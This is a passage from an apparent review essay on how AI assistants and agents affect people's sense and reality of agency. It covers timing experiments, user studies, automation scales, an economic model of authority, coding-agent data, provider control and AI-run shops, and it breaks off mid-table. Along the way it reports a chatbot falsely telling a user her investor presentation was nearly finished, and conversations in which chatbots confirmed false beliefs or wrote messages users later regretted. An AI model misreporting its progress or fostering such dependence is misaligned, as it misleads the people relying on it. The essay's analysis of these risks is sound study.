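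*Beyond the "urge to move"* describes the standard procedure, in which a participant watches a clock hand, presses a button and hears a tone shortly afterwards. She then reports where the hand was at the press or at the tone. Compared with trials in which she only presses or only hears the tone, she places the press later and the tone earlier, so the two seem closer together. This doesn't happen when a magnetic pulse to her brain makes her finger move. In a quicker version, participants estimate the interval between the press and the tone, and an estimate shorter than the true interval indicates binding.

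Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, took the measure out of the button-and-tone laboratory and into a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, followed an aircraft along its route. When another aircraft appeared in the way, someone or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and engage it with a keypress. The researchers varied who did what:

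| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Second | Software | Participant | Participant |
| Third | Software | Software | Participant |
| Full | Software | Software | Software |

After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message reported whether the conflict was resolved. Participants estimated this delay in nine trials at each level, and then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

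At each higher level of automation, participants judged the wait to be longer and gave themselves less credit for the manoeuvre. Within individuals, the two measures had an average correlation of −0.84. Participants pressed the same key at three of the levels, but what they had done before the keypress changed how closely they connected it with the result. Confirming someone else's heading felt different from confirming their own. A user who clicks Approve on an agent's plan is in much the same position as a participant at the third level.

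The experiment was small, and each person's correlation came from only four points. Automation made no reliable difference at the shortest delay. Participants with less to do may also have paid less attention, and *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* lists attention among the processes that might underlie binding.

Researchers also disagree about whether binding has much to do with intention. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites recent experiments that found comparable binding without intended actions, and notes that any effect of intention was small. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* explains binding without appealing to intention. In the model, a person is uncertain about when two events happened, but has an expectation of how much time usually separates a cause from its effect. If she thinks one event caused the other,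 her estimate of the time between them moves towards the interval she expects. The model can also produce the opposite effect, a lengthened interval after an involuntary twitch, if she perceives the twitch with a longer delay.

If this is right, the autopilot experiment measured how far participants saw their keypress as the cause of the outcome. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets it partly this way, as evidence that automation weakens people's perception of the link between an action and its effect. That perception is still worth measuring in people who supervise machines, but it doesn't directly show whether they feel in control.

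Binding is an even poorer guide to whether people feel that a choice was theirs. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) cites one experiment in which having a choice raised people's ratings of agency without changing binding, and another in which more options strengthened binding. Toida focuses on forcing, the magician's technique of steering a spectator to a particular card. Experiments have found that forced spectators can still feel they chose freely. Toida therefore separates "Did my action produce this?" from "Did this decision come from me?"

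An agent could steer a user in a similar way, even if nobody intends a trick. If it proposes a cut-off of three years and the shop owner accepts, she may remember the cut-off as her own decision. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's sense of having made the decision but not their sense of having caused the outcome. Forcing gives some reason to doubt that prediction, because magicians can steer a spectator's decision without weakening the spectator's feeling of having made it.

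### Experiments on instructing a computer

The autopilot experiment varied how many steps of a fixed procedure people took over. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) studies what happens when a person gives an instruction and the computer carries it out. In the main experiment, 50 people played a game online, and the analysis covers 47 of them. In some rounds, the player pressed the left or right arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and a ghost moved that way to win or lose ten points. In other rounds, the player pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random.

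Players underestimated the interval between their keypress and the voice by about 42 milliseconds on average, which indicates binding. They showed no binding between the voice and the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to either result. But when asked whether they had caused the ghost to move, players mostly said yes if they had picked a direction and mostly said no if they had pressed the space bar.

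Didion and colleagues conclude that people lack an instinctive feeling of agency over the final outcome of an instruction, and that designers should therefore prompt them to stop and reflect on their responsibility. The data support the recommendation better than the claim about feeling. The interval without binding started with the computer's voice rather than the player's action, and the researchers didn't ask players to estimate the whole time from keypress to movement. The result also counts against the view that any causal link produces binding, unless players doubted that the voice moved the ghost.

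The players' judgements, by contrast, were accurate. They credited themselves when their instruction determined the result, but not when they had merely started the computer. Someone who types a vague request to an agent falls between these conditions because her words determine part of the result and leave the rest to the agent. The game can't show how people judge a case like this, where they don't know how much they left to the agent.

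People can also feel little agency over outcomes when they act through other people. Didion and colleagues built on an experiment in which one person's action prompted another to press a button. The leader showed binding for the follower's action but not for its effect. The same may be true of the minister and her officials. Didion and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people who received a lot of computer assistance felt less agency, even when the assistance extended their reach by helping them achieve their goal.

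An experiment with written scenarios found a similar pattern for AI, though it is weaker evidence. In⁠ *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people each read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating of the sense of control was 5.07 with low involvement, 3.94 with moderate and 3.32 with high. But the scenarios described how much authority the human had, so participants may have been reporting what they had just read.

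### What chatbot users report and what their conversations contain

A few minutes in a laboratory can't show how people feel about their agency after months of using AI. Two studies looked at ordinary use. Beacock, Xu and colleagues observed and interviewed people in their own surroundings for an ethnographic study, *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026). In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues classified conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for signs that the conversations could leave people with less power over their own lives.

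| | Beacock and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 51 participants: 18 in New York, 19 in Singapore, 14 in Berlin | 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, plus over 500,000 that users had rated |
| Method | Video diaries, two-hour interviews at home or work, and follow-up interviews with 12 people | AI models rated each conversation from "none" to "severe", and the researchers compared a sample with human ratings |
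| What it measures | How people think AI has changed their capacity to act | Signs that a conversation could distort beliefs, value judgements or actions |
| Who did it | Researchers at Google and the consultancy Gemic, with Google's funding | Researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group |

The most common experience Beacock and colleagues recorded was a stronger sense of being able to shape one's life. They sorted the reported gains into five kinds: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people, and navigating institutions. Gains in navigating institutions were rarer, but Koh, a father in Singapore, is one of the clearest examples. He had known nothing about support services for his autistic son. After using a chatbot, he felt able to question clinicians and judge their expertise. If what he learned was accurate, he gained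 both understanding and the ability to act on it.

These feelings of agency survived serious errors. Rhonda, a business owner in New York, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she also credited AI with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, told the researchers, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," after a chatbot gave him a false figure when he asked for investment advice.

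Participants whose lives were unpredictable, with little money or support, tended to report the largest gains. Some people with stable lives and firm confidence in their own judgement reported none. Others reported both gains and worries. Travis, for example, used AI to improve his data analysis, but he caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and feared he was "getting dumb". Few participants felt any more able to influence the labour market, government or AI itself.

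The study describes what these people felt in more detail than a survey could, and it makes a good case that the feeling keeps them using AI. It can't show that they became more capable, because it selected heavy users, had no comparison group, and relied mostly on participants' own accounts of cause and effect. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory. The feeling they studied is also broader than the one in the binding experiments. It is closer to what Bandura called self-efficacy, the belief in one's own ability to do something, than to the sense of having caused a particular movement.

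Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment in a way that doesn't depend on how users feel. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Since someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they looked for an AI confirming a delusion, judging whether a user's partner is a bad person, or writing all of a user's romantic messages.

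Severe cases made up a small share of conversations. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. The researchers estimate that at a hundred million conversations a day, this rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. When moderate cases are included, some potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development.

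Potential for disempowerment can exist without loss of agency. A minister who signs letters her officials drafted has delegated many value-laden actions, but may agree with every word. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretting actions the AI had scripted in 0.018%. Some had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and then told Claude, "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never return to the chatbot to say so. The AI classifier is also imperfect, although more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating.

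Users' ratings are the most direct evidence that felt agency can differ from actual agency. In the sample of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether it concerned beliefs, values or actions. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs were also rated above average, while those with signs that users regretted their actions were rated well below average. People seem to rate a conversation lower when they notice the harm, and someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy against her usually doesn't notice it.

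That doesn't mean users like being disempowered. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They may have enjoyed the warmth or the quick answer and put up with the rest. The researchers found that potential for disempowerment became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

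The two studies could describe the same person very differently. Angela, a New Yorker with several jobs who had lost a parent and grown apart from her friends, told Beacock and colleagues that a chatbot was her adviser and "big sister". She credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Sharma and colleagues' classifier might well have flagged her conversations for relying on AI and letting it judge other people for her, and both descriptions could be true. A blood test could confirm that her prediabetes had reversed. But to judge whether she exercised her own agency in leaving her partner, someone would have to know what the chatbot told her about him, whether it was accurate, and whether she still stands by the decision.

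Both studies are mainly about chatbots, so they show what happens when people take advice or wording from an AI and then act themselves. The users who regretted their messages had pressed Send. An agent with access to their mailbox could send messages for them, and they would lose the last chance to read a message and notice that it didn't sound like them.

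## Who decides what: the person, the AI agent and its provider

An agent with access to someone's mailbox can leave a reply as a draft, ask before sending it, or send it and tell them afterwards. Engineers have ranked arrangements like these since the 1970s by how much they leave to the person rather than the machine. The company that provides an AI agent usually determines which arrangements the user can choose from.

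### Scales for dividing decisions

Thomas Sheridan, who developed the idea of supervisory control, also produced the best-known scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate the arms and sensors of underwater vehicles from a distance. They set out ten levels of automation, which later authors usually word roughly like this:

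| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
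| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

An agent that waits for the shop owner to click Approve before deleting her customer records is at level 5. At level 6, the agent deletes them unless she objects within a set time, so she could lose them while she is out at lunch. At level 7, it deletes them and then tells her.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Suppose the shop's agent reads the tables and works out by itself which customers are inactive. It then offers the owner three ways of dealing with them, waits for her choice and runs the command. This is only level 3 on the ten-level scale, because she makes the choice. But she hasn't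 seen the analysis behind the options, and if the agent overlooked orders taken by phone, all three are wrong.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank today's agents on a scale based on the role left to the user. They imagine an agent helping someone research the use of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model, tools and request the same at every level.

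As an *operator*, the user plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code. A *collaborator* shares the work with the agent, can edit its plan directly and can take over any part. The agent leads when the user is a *consultant*. It asks for her preferences and expert advice, and she can request changes but may be unable to make them herself. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

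The difference between a consultant and an approver is clearest at the end of the job. The agent asks a consultant what the report should be like, while it tells an approver that the report will be a casual document in bullet points and asks her to confirm. Both users have a say over the format, but the approver is reacting to a choice the agent has already made.

A person doesn't always give up control when a machine does more, although scales with a single dimension imply it. If the shop's agent tries out the deletion on a copy of the database and lists the customers who would disappear, the agent does more work and the owner has more control. A single level on such a scale can also hide differences between actions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, a framework from 2026, treats authority as specific to each action, so a scientist could let an agent choose which papers to read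 but not which experiment to run.

Such models also predict little about performance. Jamieson and Skraaning draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of people using automation to run complex industrial processes, and report that human factors models were of little use in predicting how well people did. The levels are still convenient for describing who is supposed to do what, but a designer can't use them to determine whether someone who clicks Approve has any idea what she is approving.

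### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who signs whatever her deputy recommends has formal authority, but her deputy has most of the real authority. Real authority depends on who has the information. Aghion and Tirole argue that subordinates have more real authority when, for example, their boss is overloaded or a decision is urgent.

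To apply their model, suppose the shop owner wants a new parcel carrier. Many contracts are on offer, most of them are bad, and the best one is worth *B* to her. She finds it with probability *E* by studying the market. That effort reduces her payoff by *cE*²/2, so each equal increase in *E* takes away more than the last. Her agent finds the contract it favours with probability *e*, and that contract is also the best one for her with probability *a*.

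If she finds the best contract, she takes it. If she doesn't and the agent has a proposal, she accepts it, because it is probably good. If neither finds anything, she stays with her present carrier and gains nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB* − *cE*²/2.

Extra effort raises her expected benefit at the rate *B*(1 − *ae*), since she would often have got the right contract from the agent anyway. It raises her costs at the rate *cE*. She does best when these rates are equal, at *E* = *B*(1 − *ae*)/*c*, so she checks less for herself when the agent is better.

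With *B* and *c* both set to 1 and *a* to 0.9, a more capable agent has these effects:

| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she finds the best contract herself (*E*) | 0.55 | about 0.15 |
| Cases settled by the agent's proposal | about 23% | 81% |
| Cases in which she accepts a contract that isn't the best for her | about 2% | about 8% |
| Cases in which neither finds anything | about 23% | about 4% |
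| Her expected payoff | about 0.60 | about 0.87 |

She keeps the right to reject any proposal, so her formal authority is the same in both columns. She is better off even though most of her real authority has gone to the agent. She accepts unsuitable contracts more often, but she now rarely ends up without a new contract, which matters more to her.

Aghion and Tirole were writing about people in firms, and applying their model to an AI agent is only an illustration. The model's favorable result also depends on some strong assumptions. With these numbers, her payoff is *ae* + (1 − *ae*)²/2, which always rises as the agent improves, so the model can't describe cases where a more capable agent leaves a person worse off.

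One reason is that a bad proposal does her no harm beyond the missed benefit. That may be roughly right for a parcel contract she can cancel, but it is wrong for a deleted sales history. If the harm from a bad proposal were five times the benefit of a good one, her best effort with the stronger agent would be 0.62 rather than 0.15. If it were more than nine times the benefit, she should never accept a proposal she hasn't checked.

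The model also assumes that she knows how far the agent's interests match hers. It assumes that the agent makes no proposal when it has nothing useful to offer, but language models often give a confident answer anyway. And it assumes that finding things out takes her the same effort however rarely she does it, although people who stop studying a market may find it harder to start again.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, employees also show more initiative when they have more real authority. An AI agent doesn't need that encouragement, but the people working beside it might. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites a model in which a firm resists delegating to an AI that performs better than its employees, because delegation would reduce the employees' incentive to develop their own judgment. In the research it collected, the same paper found only nine pieces of direct evidence on how workplaces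 actually divide such decisions.

According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. If the shop's agent presents only three of four carriers, the owner can compare them carefully and still not learn about the fourth. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* argues that approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and override the recommendation.

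One remedy is for the owner to ask a second agent to argue against the first one's choice. Older work on organisations found that competition between advocates limits how selectively each of them presents information. The remedy would probably work better if a different company had trained the second agent.

### What 400,000 coding sessions show

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest study of how people and agents divide decisions in ordinary use. It covers about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In each round of a session, the user types a prompt and Claude reads files, edits code or runs commands. A typical session has about four rounds. Just over half of the sessions were for writing, fixing or testing code, and the rest included running software,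 planning, analysing data and writing documents.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had an AI model read the transcripts. It listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

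That is close to what the shop owner would presumably want, which is to say what the clean-up is for and have the agent write the SQL. But the percentages give every decision equal weight, so naming a file and choosing to delete a table could each count as one execution decision. It is also unclear how much Claude influences the planning decisions credited to users, who may be choosing between approaches it proposed. In other data from Anthropic, offering such a choice was the most common reason for Claude Code to stop and consult the user.

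A prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred. When users made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per prompt. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16.

The model also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they usually corrected Claude or Claude usually corrected them. The rating is specific to the task, so an accountant who has never used the programming language Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notices when it gets an unusual case wrong.

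A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and about 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts seem to get more work out of each instruction, though much of the gap appears to come from their doing different work. After the researchers controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that makes about 40% more actions, whereas the raw figures show more than twice as many.

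How successful sessions appear depends on the measure used. A session counted as a *verified success* if the model judged that the person achieved what she set out to do and the transcript contained solid evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's own confirmation. Novices reached this in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or above in 28% to 33%. Novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions, and the others in 91% to 92%. These figures compare sessions of similar type, value, subject and date, with similar kinds of users.

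Expertise mattered most in sessions that ran into trouble. Novices reached verified success in 4% of these sessions and experts in 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of them, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Someone who understands the problem can presumably tell the agent what to correct, while a novice may know only that the result is wrong.

Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers. The researchers suggest that managing people may teach skills that help in directing an agent, but managers may also be more likely to tell Claude that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence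 of success.

A similar problem affects the results on expertise. Asking Claude to verify its work raises a user's expertise rating, and passing tests counts towards verified success. Someone who asks for tests is therefore likely to score higher on both, even if her software is no better. The looser measure of partial success depends less on testing and also shows novices well behind, so expertise probably matters, though the size of the effect is harder to trust.

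Relying on a model to rate the transcripts has other drawbacks. Its ratings agreed with a stronger model's on most sessions, and over 90% of the sessions it classified as creating or changing code showed code changes in automatically recorded data. But the second comparison only checks whether Claude edited a file, which is much easier to establish than who made a decision or how much someone knows. The researchers say the sessions may be too long and complex for human ratings to be a reliable standard. They couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. They also left out non-interactive use, where nobody replies between steps and people presumably leave more decisions to the agent.

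### Approving less and interrupting more

People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

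Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. In Sheridan's terms, they have moved from approving to monitoring.

The explanation is plausible, but the data also fit less flattering ones. In Claude's summary of why people interrupted, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already got enough help, so an interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from those who stop after ten even in their first sessions. Experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, which could mean that they were watching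 and saw nothing wrong, or that they weren't watching.

People were also less involved in more complicated work. Among customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. This is understandable, since approving every step of a long task is tedious, but it means people were more often absent from the tasks they would have found hardest to check afterwards. Claude did stop to request clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which helps if the requests come when it is uncertain.

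### The provider's decisions

When Anthropic collected these figures, Claude Code required users to approve every action unless they changed the settings, so some of new users' caution reflected Anthropic's choice rather than their own. A provider that sets a default decides for everyone who doesn't get round to changing it. If a company switched the default to automatic approval, it could change many users' behaviour at once without persuading any of them.

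Feng and colleagues make the same point about agents in general, arguing that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each step, or let a simple one run calculations all day unsupervised. They propose that an independent body test agents and certify the highest level of autonomy at which each may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or the setting it works in.

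Certificates would make it harder for a company to move its users from approvers to observers without anyone noticing. But they would record how much an agent involves its user, which is little evidence of whose interests the agent serves. An agent could ask permission at every step and still propose only carriers that pay its provider.

Providers can also change an agent's standing instructions, which users seldom see, and a small change can have large effects. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing the instructions. Users could tell something had changed because the replies were so strange. They would find it much harder to notice an instruction to prefer one delivery company when prices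 are similar.

The provider can also change the model itself. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users complained that they had lost GPT-4o, which they preferred. Whether to bring it back was still OpenAI's decision, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers.

Agents can favour some products without anyone instructing them to. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built an artificial online shop, randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and had several AI models buy from it. All the models favoured the top row of the page, but their preferred columns differed. They tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to choose those the shop endorsed. Different models could favour different products from the same selection, so a person's choice of agent may partly determine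 what she buys.

Sellers can exploit these habits. In the same experiments, a seller's AI sometimes won a substantially larger share of sales by making small changes to a product's description. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents bought from other agents, the buyers tended to accept the first offer they received, so speed helped a seller far more than quality did. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may shop better, but a buyer would still need some way to check.

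Aghion and Tirole's model gives a rough idea of how much favouritism could reduce the shop owner's payoff. Suppose a commission lowers the chance that the agent's favourite carrier is also the best for her from 0.9 to 0.6, while the agent remains just as good at finding contracts. If she doesn't know about the commission and checks as little as before, her expected payoff falls from about 0.87 to 0.62. If the provider discloses it, she will check more, but her payoff recovers only to 0.66 because checking takes effort. In this example, being able to switch to an agent without the bias would help her much more than disclosure.

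Leaving may be difficult. Over a year, an agent may accumulate notes on her suppliers, habits and exceptions, such as the hotel that buys every four years. European data protection law gives people a right to take the personal data they have provided to a company with them, but that right doesn't generally cover what the company has inferred from the data. An agent's notes are likely to contain both. If she has kept the SQL query the agent wrote for her, she can at least keep using it after she leaves.

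A person's ability to change agents also depends on the platforms where the agents work. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its users. Amazon accused Perplexity of entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and of disguising the agent as a person browsing. Perplexity replied that an agent acting on a user's instructions should have the same access as the user, and that Amazon wanted to keep showing people advertisements.

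Each company had a commercial interest in its argument. Amazon sells advertising and has its own shopping assistants, and Perplexity wanted customers who shop on Amazon. Both sides also have a reasonable case. A shop has to deal with the consequences when an agent orders the wrong item or exposes a password, so it has reason to want agents to identify themselves. But if platforms can admit their own agents and exclude everyone else's, a customer can choose only among the agents a platform accepts, even if she has given another agent permission to shop for her.

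### The November 2026 dispute over ceding decisions to AI

The leaders of the companies that make these agents have argued in public about how much people should let AI decide. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, written for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported a common view at Anthropic that people should leave some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees believed that humanity will hand over authority, and in many cases should. Much as in the parcel example, the reasoning is that once an AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide looks irrational.

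Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

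Other executives had been criticising the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." At a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

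Amodei responded the day the Axios report appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that efficiency and security are never worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes letting AI govern society, but distinguished this from letting it complete an entire task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought automating such tasks was clearly desirable in many cases, but said it may need to slow or stop where it threatens severe job losses or where AI builds its own successors without adequate supervision. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks on the topic.

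He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. The criticism is fair, because Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell systems that automate more and more work, and users can't tell from a statement in favour of human agency what a product does while they are away.

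Altman and Amodei both say that people should remain in control of society, and both sell agents that make decisions for their users. They may have a harder disagreement with people who think control will pass to AI whether anyone wants it or not. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this view the "silent consensus" of the AI industry and urged an audience at Harvard to reject it. He said people share it because they think the handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

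Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but it is clearest when applied to formal authority. A parliament that never votes to let AI govern could still come to depend on it for budgets, forecasts and draft laws that no member can check. The AI would only be completing tasks, and the members would still cast the votes. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within decades people will "just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science.

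AI companies face the same difficulty. Amodei wants meaningful human supervision of AI that helps build its successors, and Anthropic has said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September, as The Straits Times reports. Anthropic's staff have formal authority over all that code, but their real authority depends on how much of it they understand well enough to reject.

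## When the person becomes one component of the system

Anthropic's engineers still start the work that Claude does for them. In other workplaces, an automated process is already running, and people join it where they are needed. This arrangement is much older than AI, and the best-known study of it comes from British coal mines.

*Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951) describes what happened when mines mechanised. Eric Trist was a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute, and Ken Bamforth had been a miner. Under the older method, two or three men worked a short stretch of coal together. They chose their own workmates, agreed a price with management and did the whole job, from cutting the coal to loading it. They set their own pace and changed it when the roof or the seam changed.

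Coal-cutting machines and conveyors made it possible to work a single face up to 200 yards long. Managers divided the job into stages and spread them over three shifts, so about forty men now shared the work that each small crew had done alone. A man on the loading shift had roughly ten yards to clear. If the cutters had left his stretch in a bad state, he had to deal with it, though he hardly met them. Trist and Bamforth found miners blaming other shifts, staying away from work and settling for low output.

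The machinery didn't require any of this. Some pits ran the same equipment with teams whose members shared out the tasks themselves. Trist later wrote that these teams split their pay equally and practised "responsible autonomy". When the Tavistock researchers compared two longwall faces in one seam, men in the self-regulating team missed about 8% of shifts, compared with 20% in the conventional team. The comparison covers only two faces, but it supports the principle that researchers took from the coal studies, which is that social and technical arrangements should be designed together instead of fitting one around the other afterwards.

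Allsop and Wray argue in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that miners kept their autonomy through new technology and new payment systems, but lost it when full automation brought surveillance. On this account, the crews' freedom depended partly on managers being unable to see what they did.

### Dividing work between people and machines

Engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding which tasks go to people and which go to machines. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, generalising from cases and using judgment. Machines were better at reacting fast, applying force smoothly, repeating a task, calculating and doing many things at once.

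Much of the people's list now describes AI models too. If designers give each task to whichever side does it better, the person's share shrinks with every new model, and nobody has to consider whether the remaining tasks make a sensible job. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks may have little to do with one another.

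Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, propose treating the person and the machine as partners in one control loop, where both can contribute to what the system perceives, aims at and does. In their example from emergency care, an algorithm predicts from health data what a patient's treatment will require, and the staff add that the patient doesn't speak the local language. Schrills and Franke haven't yet tested whether this framework predicts behaviour. It improves on Fitts's list by making the aim a separate item, so a designer has to decide whether the person has any say in it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly recommends planning where human judgment goes rather than minimising the number of human actions.

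### Six roles in an AI-run business

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

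In August the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, though it issued warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and judge whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

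The company also ran a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona, which sent the baristas their instructions through the messaging service Slack. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, lists Mona's purchases, among them 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Between them, the two businesses supply an example of each role that people usually hold in an AI-run process:

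| Role | Who held it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | Andon Labs | Told Luna to open a shop and make a profit |
| Supplier of missing information | Andon Labs | Pointed Luna to the forgotten attendance policy |
| Approver | Andon Labs | Reviewed the recommended dismissal |
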